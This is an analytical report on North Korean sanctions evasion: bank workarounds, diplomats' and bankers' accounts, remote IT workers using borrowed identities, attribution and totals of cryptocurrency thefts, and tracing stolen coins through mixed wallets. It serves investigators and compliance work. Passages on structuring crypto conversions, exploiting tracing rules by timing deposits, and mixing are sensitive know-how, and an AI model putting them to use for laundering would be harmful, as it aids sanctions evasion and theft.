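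The court upheld Chinpo's conviction for unlicensed remittance. Chinpo had argued that the Bank of China, a licensed bank, made the transfers. The court held that Chinpo had accepted other people's money and sent it on in its own name, thereby concealing the true payers, which the licensing law was meant to prevent. Prosecutors could prove this charge from the payment records and related emails. For the sanctions charge they also had to connect a payment to a weapons programme, which is rarely possible from bank records. The fine for unlicensed remittance was the maximum for the offence, but it was less than 0.25 per cent of the money Chinpo had moved.

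### Ways round the correspondent system

Chinpo was a separate company doing a favour for a client. North Korean businesses and banks could also appear to a foreign bank as local customers from the start, or arrange payments so that the money did not have to leave the country.

Uganda's National Housing and Construction Company formed a joint venture with MKP and paid it an advance of $3,627,762. A bank would have seen a Ugandan housing company paying a Malaysian builder. Uganda told the Panel that the relationship ended in early 2014, when MKP could not finish the work. The Panel investigated more than 200 possible joint ventures and similar partnerships that should have closed by January 2018, though some turned out not to exist or to have no North Korean connection.

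Governments disagreed about what counted as a joint venture. Russia told the Panel that a limited company registered in Russia was a Russian legal person even if its only founder was North Korean, and that the ban therefore did not apply to it. One company registered in Russia, Sakorenma, belonged partly to GENCO and partly to a Russian citizen. It had an account at a Russian bank and won supply contracts from Russian state agencies in June 2018. If the agencies paid in roubles, no bank in New York would have a record of the payments, but the Russian company register listed GENCO as an owner.

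North Korean banks also used companies abroad that did not look like banks. The order to end correspondent relations applies to accounts that banks hold with each other, but a company such as DCB Finance, the British Virgin Islands arm of Daedong Credit Bank, could open an account as an ordinary business and use it to make payments for Daedong's customers. The foreign bank then had the equivalent of a correspondent account without knowing it.

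Daedong Credit Bank also had a foreign owner. Li Zhengang, a Chinese citizen, had held 70 per cent of it since 2011, and Korea Daesong Bank, itself under UN sanctions, owned the rest. Chinese officials visited one of Li's companies in Dandong and told the Panel that it had four employees and had done about $300,000 of business in two years. They also said he had stopped trading with North Korea in 2018.

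Shares in another North Korean bank, Ryugyong Commercial Bank, were sold through Singapore. Ri Ik, a North Korean who worked there for a trading company called OCN, had the authority to agree the sale. Two foreign companies paid for the shares with four transfers to the account of OCN's sister company, three of $499,970 and one of $499,935. These look like four payments of $500,000 from which banks along the way had deducted charges of $30 or $65. Four invoices for goods are seldom for exactly $500,000 each, so a bank that looked at the amounts would have had reason to question the payments even if it had never heard of the companies.

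North Korean banks also settled foreign bills by offsetting debts in a ledger, as Dandong Hongxiang had done for one of them. *2019 U.N. North Korea Panel of Experts Report* (Kassenova, 2019), a summary for financial institutions, explains how the banks' own agents abroad did this. A North Korean importer pays its bank at home, and the bank tells its agent abroad to pay the foreign supplier, often from an account in a front company's name.

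Suppose a factory in Pyongyang buys $100,000 of machine parts from China. It pays its bank in Pyongyang, and the bank's agent in Dalian pays the supplier. The same month, a Chinese customer pays $80,000 into the agent's account for North Korean goods, and the bank in Pyongyang credits the exporter. The two sides have traded $180,000 of goods, and no money has crossed the border. The bank owes its agent's account $20,000, which next month's exports may cover. If the gap grows too large, couriers carry cash across the border to close it.

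Kassenova wrote that this lets North Korean companies trade "without much trace in the formal financial system". That is true of the North Korean side, but the payment from Dalian to the supplier is an ordinary bank transfer, and the supplier's bank has a record of it. If the supplier is paid in dollars, a bank in New York probably has one too. The investigator cannot see which North Korean company the agent was paying for. Other buyers could use the same method. A Chinese company whose foreign affiliate already earned dollars could have the affiliate pay for AI servers, and no payment would leave China.

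The agent's account may still look odd because it serves many North Korean companies at once, so its customers buy one kind of goods while its suppliers sell another. Customs data may show parts arriving in North Korea for an importer that has never made a foreign payment. Investigators may also find the ledger on a seized computer. Cash is harder to interpret. In October 2018 Russian customs officers caught a North Korean ship's captain with $179,900 in undeclared cash, which could have been trading profits, wages or money a bank was moving to settle its accounts.

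Telephone records can show a link to Pyongyang that the payments do not. The Panel found that Ri Ik made 1,840 calls from three numbers between February 2014 and April 2016. At least 76 of them went to a telephone number used by two North Korean banks, the Foreign Trade Bank and the Bank of East Land.

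## Accounts held by diplomats, bank representatives and remote workers

North Korea also moves money through accounts that belong to individuals. An embassy clerk or a banker posted abroad can open one with a real passport and then use it for the state. A programmer who works online under a foreigner's name can collect his pay through that foreigner's account.

Banks learn less from know-your-customer checks on diplomats, bank representatives and remote workers than from checks on companies. When a company applies for an account, the bank has to ask who owns it. When a person applies, a passport seems to show whose account it is, but the bank usually has to rely on the customer to say whose money will pass through it. But the bank can see how the customer uses the account, and it still has the statements after the customer leaves the country.

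### Diplomats and the one-account limit

In 2016 the Security Council limited North Korean missions and diplomats to one bank account each. It probably did not bar them from foreign banks altogether because an embassy needs an account to pay its staff and bills. The limit reduces the number of bank statements to read, but someone has to enforce it across all the banks in a country. North Korea had 47 embassies in 2020, according to *UN Report Highlights How North Korea's Embassies Help Pyongyang Flout Sanctions* (2020), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

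The UN Panel of Experts (2018) found that Kim Yu Jin, who represented North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in Austria, had opened accounts there in the bank's name at three or more institutions. He had opened others in his own name and in the names of a company called Korea Ungum and an embassy employee's wife. Another member of the embassy, Pak Kang Son, had accounts at four banks. An embassy employee with one account looks normal, and no bank could see the accounts held at the others.

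By October 2017 Austria had closed 12 accounts held by people connected with the embassy. Kim left the country when his accreditation ran out. Austria told the Panel that it had done more than the Council required, because the limit mentions only diplomats and consular officers. Kim had belonged to the embassy's administrative and technical staff. The Panel thought the limit covered everyone who worked at an embassy. Austria's reading is closer to the wording, but it leaves an obvious gap, since a bank's representative can take a clerical post. The Panel asked governments to apply the limit to all embassy staff, to stop diplomats from opening accounts in relatives' names, and to check that accounts close when a posting ends.

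Immunity makes such cases harder to investigate. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host country may not arrest or prosecute a diplomat, and his home, papers and most of his property are off limits to the police. Administrative and technical staff have much of the same protection. A bank can still close a diplomat's account, and the host government can expel him without giving a reason. These cases therefore tend to end with the accounts closed and the account holder leaving the country, and few of the facts come out in court.

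The one-account limit also helps show whether an embassy is earning money from its buildings, a practice the Council banned in the same resolution. Two Bulgarian companies rented property from the embassy in Sofia. The Bulgarian authorities could confirm that neither had paid anything into the embassy's only account in the country since the start of 2017. But one of them, Technologica, was renovating its building in exchange for 40 months' free use, so there were no rent payments to appear in the account.

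A hostel in Berlin was paying the embassy €38,000 a month. Germany made such leases an administrative offence in May 2017, and the embassy gave its tenants notice that August, but they refused to leave. According to FDD, Germany and Poland had told the Panel by 2020 that all business on embassy premises had stopped, while Romania and Bulgaria had not yet replied to the Panel's latest questions.

### An intelligence officer's family accounts

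Kim Su-Gwang, an officer of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, worked at an international organisation as cover. He opened at least six accounts at two large Italian banks, in various combinations of his own name and those of his father, mother, sister and wife. His mother was a holder of three, although Italian records showed she had never been to the country.

One account, held in dollars, received his salary and his father's pension from another international organisation. These deposits looked legitimate, but the withdrawals were unusual. The UN Panel of Experts found that somebody had repeatedly withdrawn the maximum amount of cash in Rome, Moscow, Beijing, Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur, using several cards at the same machine within minutes. One card was used in Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur in February and March 2014, around the time of Ryang Su Nyo's arrest in Malaysia in the Glocom case.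 The timing gave the Panel a reason to compare the cases, though it does not connect them by itself.

France had frozen the assets of Kim, his father and his sister in January 2014. A national freeze applies only in the country that orders it, so the salary and pension kept arriving in Italy. Two months after the freeze, Kim's wife opened a new account there, giving his employer's address. He lost the job in January 2015, but the account was still open and registered to that address when the Panel reported three years later. The banks had closed all the other accounts the Panel knew about. By then Kim had spent part of 2017 as North Korea's deputy trade representative in Belarus, and had gone shopping in neighbouring countries in a car with diplomatic plates.

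While only France had acted against him, a sanctions-list check in Italy would have missed him. His employer's letter ending his contract would have been a better prompt for the bank, if someone had sent it a copy.

### Bank representatives abroad

After the Council ordered banks to end correspondent relations with North Korean banks, those banks' representatives abroad became more useful, because they could pay their customers' foreign bills themselves. The Panel investigated more than 30 of these representatives, who worked in China, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates in 2017. A November 2016 rule required governments to expel them, but Ku Ja Hyong, who represented the Foreign Trade Bank in Libya, was still travelling to Dubai and Jeddah after that.

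Some representatives personally handled large sums. In the *Wise Honest* case, a bank president arranged a coal broker's $760,000 fee. Glocom's payments were more routine. Someone from the network deposited cash in one of its accounts at Daedong Credit Bank in Pyongyang. On the same day or the next, Kim Chol Sam, the bank's representative in Dalian, had a Hong Kong company pay the same sum to a supplier in Singapore or Malaysia. The supplier's bank could not have known about the deposit. An investigator with the records from both ends could match the deposit to the payment by date and amount, as the Panel did.

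Nam Sok Chan controlled two accounts at the International Arab Bank of Tunisia through Chinese passport holders. The bank froze one, which held $25,869.70, in July 2015, but took more than a year longer to freeze the other, which held $181,730. The case shows how a bank can look at the wrong name, since a search for Nam's name among account signatories would have found the second account at once.

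Signatories also helped trace the Foreign Trade Bank's staff. In 1999 the Foreign Trade Bank opened an account at another Tunisian bank in the name of a front company, Kartos, and kept it until 2012. It named new signatories from time to time so that the account could stay in use as its representatives moved between offices. The account forms therefore listed the people it had sent abroad. The Panel also obtained a 2011 payment order that the representative in Libya had faxed to the embassy in Vienna for his colleague in Austria. The one-page order was for transfers to accounts in Tunisia, and it connected the cases in the three countries.

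In two other cases the customers hid little, and bank staff approved them even though the checks had collected the right facts. A representative of Korea Daesong Bank applied to a major European bank for a euro account. The European bank's checklist recorded bad publicity about the applicants, the lack of audited accounts and the fact that North Korea's central bank was the regulator, but its compliance department still recommended approval. Kim Chang Hyok, Glocom's representative in Malaysia, told his bank there that he was North Korean, that the money came from North Korea and that he planned to open a factory. He was the only signatory for Glocom's two Malaysian companies and also had four personal accounts, from which he made 63 cash withdrawals in less than two years.

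The UN Panel of Experts wrote to more than ten governments about accounts like these. One replied that it had identified 99 of the 125 accounts on the Panel's list and closed all but one of those, whose holder was not under sanctions. The Panel named ten governments whose replies had helped it study how the accounts worked. They did not include any of the five countries where it had located the bankers, although China answered questions about particular people, saying for instance that Kim Chol Sam had gone home in October 2016. So the Panel's best bank evidence came from places that were no longer central to the network and may never have been.

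North Korea still moved money through China after the Panel closed. According to the MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), Yu Pu Ung, an official in Shenyang working for Tanchon Commercial Bank, processed nearly $4 million for North Korean clients in late 2023 using UnionPay, China's main bank card brand. One government in the team gave China his address, passport and bank details in 2024, but he was still at work in early 2025. He had used cards from at least 15 Chinese banks, so only UnionPay or a regulator could have added up the total. If the cards were in other people's names, the banks may not have known he was involved.

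### Remote workers and borrowed names

Some of Yu's clients were information technology (IT) workers. North Korea trains programmers and designers who work online for foreign companies, usually while pretending to be from another country. The MSMT states estimated that in early 2025 there were 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China, 150 to 300 in Russia and 20 to 40 in Laos, with a few more in Africa and Cambodia. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. In 2023 the Panel had estimated that between 3,000 and 10,000 were abroad. Some have gone home since, but the two ranges are so far apart that the teams must also have counted differently.

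The income figures are hard to match with the headcount. The MSMT states believe the workers earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024. Their figures imply roughly 1,450 to 3,200 workers, including those at home. At the states' average of $10,000 a month, that many people would earn between $174 million and $384 million a year, so most of the income range requires more workers or higher pay. Both are possible, since the states call their count conservative and say the best workers can earn $100,000 a month.

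Each team has a manager who sets monthly targets and finds the identity papers and payment accounts that his workers need. A worker owes about half his income to his organisation, though the share varies. The government, his superiors and foreign partners may all take a cut, and he may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent. The organisations at the top include the Reconnaissance General Bureau and the ministries behind the nuclear and missile programmes, which are on the UN sanctions list.

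Before any of this money reaches North Korea, an employer has to pay someone who appears to be an ordinary freelancer. A collaborator in Argentina ran more than 20 accounts at Payoneer, an online payment company, for two North Korean workers. Most of the account holders were Argentines who were paid to lend their names. The collaborator helped the workers get through security questions and requests for documents. Payoneer could correctly verify an account holder and still not detect who was using the account, because the documents belonged to a real person who was willing to vouch for them. A cloud company would have the same difficulty with a genuine customer who rented computing power for somebody else.

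The onward payments are easier to question. The MSMT described money arriving in one country and quickly moving to apparently unrelated people in another, such as China, for no clear reason. Its advice to employers includes checking bank details against identity papers and asking why a worker wants his pay sent to an account in a different name. Neither step helps when the worker has borrowed both the papers and the account from the same person.

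Employers also send laptops to new staff. Christina Chapman, an American in Arizona, kept these laptops running at her home so that workers overseas could control them and appear to be in the United States. Her scheme reached more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million for her and North Korea. She pleaded guilty in 2025. Each company had a single worker at an unremarkable address, but a staffing agency that had placed several of these workers could have noticed that their laptops all went to the same house. The scheme also showed up in tax records, where wages reported under stolen identities left more than 70 Americans with tax liabilities for income they had not earned.

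Arresting one helper can cut off many remote workers. In 2024 Polish authorities arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supported at least 300 remote workers with accounts and laptops. Soon afterwards, workers at two or more American companies lost their jobs because they could no longer reach the laptops. But helpers are cheap to replace. By 2025 brokers in Ukraine were selling a set of verified accounts, with a computer to run them from, for $120 to $160.

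Sanctions on the people who collect the money have had mixed results. In April 2023 the US Treasury listed Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, but he was still moving money from China in 2024. In May 2023 it listed Kim Sang Man, who had paid workers in Vladivostok, Shenyang and Dubai, and the United States has frozen six of his cryptocurrency wallets. Payment companies have caused the workers more immediate trouble by closing accounts, which has delayed or blocked their wages. Some workers now convert their pay into cryptocurrency, apparently keeping below about $5,000 or $6,000 a day to avoid attention.

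In Russia, much of this disguise may be unnecessary. A company in Vladivostok agreed to take 25 IT workers for ten years from early 2025, at an average of at least $1,200 a month, and to open Russian bank accounts for them. Its bank would be dealing with the workers themselves, under their own names. The UN bans employing them, but only Russia can enforce that ban there.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, from a research site on North Korea, praised the case studies but found the account of the money scattered. The MSMT had listed many ways of moving wages without showing how they fitted together, so a government could not tell which banks or brokers mattered most. This criticism is fair for most cases, though Yu's case connects a sanctioned bank to a particular IT team's worker. The MSMT also attributed many findings only to information from a participating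 state, which leaves outsiders with names and sums but no documents to check. Some figures have already been misreported. 38 North gave typical earnings as $3,500 to $10,000 a month, but in the MSMT's text $3,500 was the lowest target one manager had set.

38 North also objected that the MSMT had treated IT workers as a branch of North Korea's hacking units, when many of them do the work and collect the pay. It cited the 2024 theft of $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from the online game Munchables, which the MSMT had linked to probable IT workers. The thieves knew enough about the game's code to take the money, but then struggled to move it.

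## Cyber theft: attributing it, counting it and linking it to weapons

North Korea's hackers probably bring in more money than its remote workers do. In its last report, of March 2024, the Panel wrote that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. According to iTnews Asia's *UN experts investigate 58 cyberattacks by North Korea*, the Panel valued the attacks at about $3 billion and wrote that they "reportedly help fund" the country's weapons of mass destruction. There is good evidence that North Korea carried out many of the thefts. The $3 billion total is less certain, and the claim that the money funds weapons rests largely on statements by unnamed governments.

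### Linking a theft to North Korea

In August 2018 thieves took about $13.5 million from Cosmos Bank in Pune, India. The UN Panel of Experts' final report of March 2019, quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2019), described more than 14,000 cash withdrawals in 28 countries and further transfers to a company in Hong Kong. The Panel's midterm report of August 2019 (UN Panel of Experts, 2019) gave slightly different figures of $13 million and 23 countries. It also said that the withdrawals took five hours and that the Hong Kong company received 139 million rupees, or about $2 million, in three transfers. That leaves about $11 million in cash, or roughly $800 per withdrawal.

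A cash machine normally pays out only after the bank's computers approve the withdrawal. In thefts of this kind, hackers install malware (malicious software) on those computers so that they approve withdrawals they should refuse. Accomplices then have to withdraw the cash from machines in many countries at the same time. The Panel thought this suggested coordination with North Koreans abroad and possibly help from organised crime.

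These accomplices are the easiest to catch, but they may know little about who planned the theft. After thieves stole $18 million from Standard Bank of South Africa in 2016, Japanese police arrested about 260 suspects, some of them members of organised crime groups. The suspects had used forged cards at about 1,700 cash machines in Japan. The Japanese reply quoted by the Panel did not mention North Korea. Costa Rica also confirmed an attack on one of its financial institutions without saying who was responsible. Investigators usually have to study the hacking tools to identify the hackers.

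Hackers reuse code because writing new malware takes time. The Panel found that attacks on South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency, used tools and code similar to those in earlier attacks on the country's security and defence organisations. Investigators had attributed the earlier attacks to North Korea. Linking the exchange attacks to North Korea in this way depends on that attribution being correct, and similar code may also come from other hackers, who can copy it once it is public.

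Similar methods are weaker evidence of who carried out an attack than similar code. The Panel noted that many hackers break in the same ways, such as through a deceptive email, an infected website or a known flaw that the victim has not fixed. It thought that North Korean hackers stood out more for attacking banks and for destroying data to cover their tracks. When they took about $10 million from Banco de Chile in 2018, they disabled 9,000 of the bank's computers to distract its staff.

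The websites and servers that malware uses to communicate with its controllers can also link one attack to another. In October 2024 hackers took $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency business. One of them had posed as a former contractor and sent a developer a file that displayed an ordinary document while it installed malware. The malware contacted a website whose name suggested a Tokyo news service. According to the MSMT, the site had existed since December 2022, and its private registration gave no useful name. However, one MSMT government had identified another script in 2024 that worked the same way. The MSMT attributes the theft to Citrine Sleet, a hacking group under North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau.

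Cryptocurrency thefts leave another kind of evidence, because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A wallet holds the secret key that lets its owner move the money, so if the proceeds of two thefts reach the same wallet, whoever holds its key controls both sums. This links the thefts more strongly than similar code does, since outsiders can't copy the key, but the wallet could belong to a launderer who works for several groups of thieves. The Record's *UN probing 58 alleged crypto heists by North Korea worth $3 billion* describes a case in which North Korean hackers and a South Korean company collected about $2.6 million from more than 700 victims of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Some of the money reportedly went to a wallet that belonged to the Lazarus Group, a common name for several of the Reconnaissance General Bureau's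 hacking teams. Investigators can use this as evidence only if they have already established who owned the wallet.

Code, servers and wallets can show that the same people carried out several thefts, but investigators usually need intelligence or evidence from a criminal case to show that those people work for the North Korean government. The computer security news site CyberScoop reported that the Panel had relied on an American indictment when it blamed North Korea for the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016. An indictment is only an accusation, though, and governments keep much of the other evidence secret. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over several attacks. The MSMT links two of them, the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware, to Chosun Expo Joint Venture, a front company for the Reconnaissance General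 Bureau. Investigators therefore need to study front companies in hacking cases too.

The published sources are also not fully independent of one another. The Panel's list of attacks drew on governments, company statements, security firms and press articles. The MSMT states compiled their list with Chainalysis and Mandiant, which investigate cryptocurrency crime and hacking, and cited the Panel's earlier reports on how North Korea organises its hackers. If all these sources name the same culprit, they may be repeating one original finding.

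Identifying the North Korean unit responsible is harder still. The Panel found that the groups increasingly shared tools and servers, which helps to identify the country but makes the units difficult to tell apart. In its table of thefts, the MSMT attributes the loss of $55 million from the exchange BTCTurk to TraderTraitor, another group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, but elsewhere in the same report it cites a private company and lists BTCTurk among thefts by IT workers. When hackers targeted the email account of a Panel member in 2023, the Panel said only that they were "probably Kimsuky", another of the Bureau's groups.

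The MSMT gives a date, an amount and usually a victim for 40 thefts, but it explains how the hackers got in for only a few. In the case of WazirX, an Indian exchange that lost about $235 million in July 2024, investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three company devices that approved the transfer. Security researchers could only suggest how the hackers had altered the transfer. The MSMT still blames TraderTraitor for the theft, and says its members could attribute every theft on the list to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty". It must therefore be relying on other evidence, such as the route the money took or intelligence from a member state, but outsiders cannot tell which.

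### Why the totals differ

The Panel, the MSMT, the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs and the blockchain security company CertiK have published totals for different periods.

| Source | Period | Attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 2019 midterm report | to mid-2019 | at least 35 under investigation | up to $2 billion |
| Panel, 2024 final report | 2017 to 2023 | 58 suspected | about $3 billion |
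| MSMT | 2024 | 31 | $1.19 billion |
| MSMT | January to September 2025 | 9 | $1.65 billion |
| TRM Labs | since 2017 | 100 | $12.8 billion |
| CertiK | to early 2026 | 263 | $6.75 billion |

The 2019 figure covers banks as well as cryptocurrency, and the Panel attributed it only to "some estimates". The thefts it listed add up to much less, with about $190 million in completed bank thefts, including $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, and about $150 million in cryptocurrency thefts. In its March report, the Panel had also given losses of $571 million at five Asian exchanges, based on private research. Most of that came from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange missing from the August list. Even with the whole $571 million added, the total is below $1 billion.

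The attempted bank thefts on the same list total about $1.95 billion. The $2 billion estimate may include money that the hackers tried to steal but never received, or thefts that the Panel did not list. The list also has at least one probable duplicate. A $13 million theft in India in August 2018 appears under cryptocurrency, with the same date, country and amount as the Cosmos Bank theft.

The gap between what North Korea's hackers tried to steal and what they got also helps explain why the country turned to cryptocurrency. They tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh Bank and got $81 million. Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan recovered all but $500,000 of the $60 million they tried to take, and the Bank of Valletta in Malta had its transfers reversed in 2019. Banks can often recall a payment if they notice it in time, but nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, although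 an exchange may freeze the money later. According to the MSMT, the Reconnaissance General Bureau formed a team to steal cryptocurrency in 2016 or 2017, after its first successes against banks.

The Panel's total of $3 billion for 2017 to 2023 covers suspected attacks that were still under investigation, and the Panel closed less than two months after publishing it. For 2023 alone, the Panel counted 17 thefts worth about $750 million. The Record named 13 of them, worth about $711 million, so the other four were worth about $40 million together. Two of the 13 happened on 22 November, one at the exchange HTX and the other at a related service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. Another analyst could reasonably count these two as a single attack, which would lower the number of thefts but not the total value.

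The MSMT counted only thefts that its members could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so its totals are minimums. It also left out the Munchables theft, in which the thieves returned the money. Thefts from DMM Bitcoin, PlayDapp and WazirX make up 70 per cent of the 2024 total, and the theft from the exchange Bybit makes up nearly 90 per cent of the 2025 total. The MSMT is less careful with smaller groups. It says that one of them, CryptoCore, stole at least $33.5 million between January 2024 and May 2025, but the thefts it attributes to CryptoCore in its tables for those months total about $82 million.

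The official counts since 2017 add up to 98 attacks and about $5.8 billion. TRM Labs counts 100 attacks and $12.8 billion, an average of $128 million an attack. It must either have put a higher value on some of the same thefts or included some very large ones that the others left out. CertiK's total is only slightly higher than the official one but covers far more attacks, with an average of about $26 million each, probably because it includes many small thefts.

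The estimated value of a theft can depend heavily on the date used to value it. In April 2017 hackers took 3,618 bitcoins, then worth $4.8 million, from the South Korean exchange Youbit. At $50,000 a bitcoin, they would be worth about $181 million. Even values from around the time of a theft can vary. The Panel's entry for NiceHash, a Slovenian company robbed in December 2017, lists both "70+M" dollars and $63.92 million. Lesser-known tokens are also hard to value because a thief who tries to sell a large amount at once may get far less than the quoted price.

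Counts also have different end dates and require different levels of certainty that North Korea was responsible. A firm that includes probable cases will have a higher total than one that includes only well-documented ones, and a single doubtful theft the size of Coincheck can add hundreds of millions of dollars. The MSMT's figures are the most useful for comparing one year with another, mainly because it lists each theft separately. A reader who doubts an attribution can subtract that theft, which isn't possible with a single total for a whole decade.

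### Whether the money pays for weapons

In 2019 an unnamed government told the Panel that North Korea's cyberattacks "contribute to the DPRK's WMD programme". The Panel attributed this view to that state in the body of its midterm report. But in the summary, which more people read, it wrote without attribution that the hackers raised money for the country's weapons of mass destruction.

According to more precise figures in the Panel's 2024 report, North Korea earned about 50 per cent of its foreign currency from cyber operations, and these operations paid for about 40 per cent of its weapons programmes. Each figure came from a single unnamed state, so outsiders cannot check how it was calculated.

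The 50 per cent figure at least describes something an analyst could measure, though this requires an estimate of all North Korea's foreign earnings, including secret arms sales. The MSMT states estimated that cryptocurrency thefts provided about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024. Thefts that year came to $1.19 billion, which implies total earnings of about $3.6 billion. If the 50 per cent figure refers to 2023, when hackers stole $750 million, total earnings that year were only about $1.5 billion. Earnings could have more than doubled in a year, since the MSMT reported billions of dollars in weapons sales to Russia and said that these had reduced the share from theft. But the two estimates may also have counted different things. The MSMT valued the cryptocurrency at the time of theft and did not deduct laundering losses, so the share that North Korea could spend was smaller.

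The 40 per cent figure is harder to interpret because money is interchangeable. Suppose a government earns $600 million from trade and $400 million from theft, and spends $300 million on missile parts and $700 million on fuel, food and luxury goods. One analyst could say theft paid for 40 per cent of the missile parts, because it provided 40 per cent of the income. Others could say it paid for all of them or none of them, because either source of income was enough to cover the cost. The accounts are equally consistent with all three answers, so unless the government keeps stolen money in a separate fund, the percentage depends on the analyst's method.

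How much cyber theft helps North Korea's weapons programmes depends on what the government would have bought without the stolen money. If its leaders put weapons first, they would have cut other imports, and theft would mostly be paying for those. If they were already short of foreign currency for missile parts, they would have bought fewer parts. To find out, an analyst would need budget records, or evidence of whether purchases for the weapons programmes fell after years when hackers stole less. Payments from a wallet containing stolen cryptocurrency to a supplier of missile parts would be the most direct evidence that theft funds weapons, but the government might still have bought the parts with other money without the theft.

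The MSMT came closest to this when it found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used to make munitions. KOMID, the arms dealer on the UN sanctions list, also used cryptocurrency for payments and sales. These cases show that some of the country's arms trade runs on cryptocurrency, but not that the coins were stolen, since KOMID can earn cryptocurrency from its own sales and some IT workers convert their wages into it.

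There is better evidence about the organisations involved. The Reconnaissance General Bureau runs most of the groups behind the thefts and has also used Green Pine, the sanctioned arms company, to buy and sell weapons. Some of the stolen money therefore probably helps pay for weapons, but this evidence gives no basis for estimating what share.

North Korea has denied accusations of hacking in the past, and its mission to the UN did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the Panel's findings in 2024, according to iTnews Asia. A general denial does not address evidence about specific code or wallets, but it is easier to maintain when many of the published claims come from governments that withhold their names and evidence. Russia either denied or declined to comment on several incidents the Panel asked it about, even though the hackers' targets included companies in Russia.

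To freeze a wallet, a government has to show only that the wallet belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau or to someone acting for it, not that the money will pay for weapons. The UN asset freeze covers everything that belongs to the Bureau, whatever it plans to buy, and the Panel investigated the thefts as possible breaches of that freeze. In the Chinpo Shipping case, by contrast, prosecutors failed because they could not connect a payment to a nuclear or missile programme.

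## Following stolen cryptocurrency until it becomes spendable money

Before a government can freeze stolen cryptocurrency, somebody has to find the wallet it went to. This is easier than tracing dollars in one respect, because anyone with a computer can look up most cryptocurrency transfers, while investigators need a subpoena or a cooperative bank to see a dollar payment. But the public record stops where somebody sells the coins for ordinary money, and thieves can do a lot before then to make the transfers hard to follow.

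### What a blockchain records and leaves out

A blockchain entry gives the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. An address is a string of letters and numbers that works like an account number, except that anyone can create one in seconds without showing identification, and can create thousands. The entry contains no names and usually no reason for the payment. The blockchain also doesn't record what happens inside an exchange. When two customers of the same exchange trade, the exchange only updates its own books.

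Analysts therefore begin by working out which addresses belong to the same owner. A bitcoin wallet holds separate sums, like banknotes of odd values, and its owner has to spend each one whole. Suppose he has 0.93 bitcoin at one address and 0.51 at another, and wants to pay somebody 1 bitcoin. He puts both sums into one transaction, sends 1 to the seller and returns 0.44 to himself, usually at a new address. Spending each sum requires its own secret key, so the same person probably holds both keys. Because 0.44 is not a round number, it looks like change, and the analyst can add the new address to the group.

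With ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, each address has a single balance and a simple payment comes from one address, so analysts look instead at who supplied the ether for fees. A new address normally can't send anything until it receives a little ether to cover the network's fee, and a thief with thousands of addresses may fund them all from the same source. Many exchanges also give each customer a personal deposit address, so two wallets that pay into the same one probably belong to the same customer or to people who do business together.

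These groups are only probable. If an analyst wrongly joins a thief's address to one that an exchange uses for all its customers, thousands of unrelated customers will look like accomplices. To identify who controls a group, the analyst needs evidence from outside the blockchain, such as an exchange's customer records or a seized computer.

### Stolen coins in a mixed wallet

Thieves seldom keep stolen coins apart from other money. Suppose a wallet receives 30 stolen coins, then 70 clean ones, and sends 50 to an exchange. The blockchain records all three transfers, but the coins are interchangeable, so investigators need a rule to decide how many of the 50 to count as stolen.

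If a wallet receives 30 stolen coins, then 70 clean ones, and then pays out 50, the number of stolen coins in the payment depends on the tracing rule. Under the strictest rule, all 50 count as stolen because the wallet has held stolen coins. Under a proportional rule, the payment has the same share of stolen coins as the wallet, 30 per cent, so 15 count as stolen. Under first-in, first-out, coins leave in the order they arrived, so the payment consists of the 30 stolen coins and 20 clean ones. Under last-in, first-out, none count as stolen because the 70 clean coins arrived last and cover the whole payment.

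| Rule | Stolen coins in the 50 sent | Stolen coins in the 50 left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 50 | 50 |
| Proportional | 15 | 15 |
| First-in, first-out | 30 | 0 |
| Last-in, first-out | 0 | 30 |

Under the strictest rule, mixing 30 stolen coins with 70 others makes all 100 count as stolen. If an exchange then pays its customers from the mixed funds, the coins they receive count as stolen too. The rule helps an investigator decide which wallets to examine, but a court could hardly use it to decide how much to confiscate.

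The proportional rule keeps the stolen total at 30 coins but spreads it over more coins. If the exchange's wallet already holds 50 clean coins, the stolen share falls from 30 per cent to 15, and after four more such mixes it is below 1 per cent. An exchange that blocks only deposits above a set percentage would let the money through, even though the mixture still contains the same 15 stolen coins.

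First-in, first-out avoids this because it treats every coin as either stolen or clean. English courts have applied it to running bank accounts since *Clayton's Case* in 1816, though they depart from it when the result would be unfair. But the result depends on the order of the deposits. If the 70 clean coins had arrived first, none of the 50 would count as stolen. A thief who knows which rule an exchange uses can time his deposits to exploit it.

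Bitcoin reduces the problem by keeping sums separate. Someone who held the stolen 30 and a separate 70 could pay the 50 from the 70 alone, and everyone could see that the stolen 30 had not moved. The rules matter once the owner combines the two sums in one transaction. They also affect published figures, so two firms tracing the same theft can honestly disagree about how much of it reached a particular service.

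### Mixers, bridges, brokers and payment firms

A mixer takes coins from many people and pays each of them back with other people's coins. If ten people each put in one coin and each take one out at a new address, an observer has a one-in-ten chance of matching a particular person to the right withdrawal. This works best for small, equal sums. If a thief puts in 900 coins and everyone else together puts in 100, investigators can tell that most of what comes out is his.

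In a coinjoin, a form of bitcoin mixing, participants combine their payments into a single transaction. This makes it false to assume that one person controls all the bitcoin spent in a transaction, so analysts have to recognise coinjoins and treat them separately.

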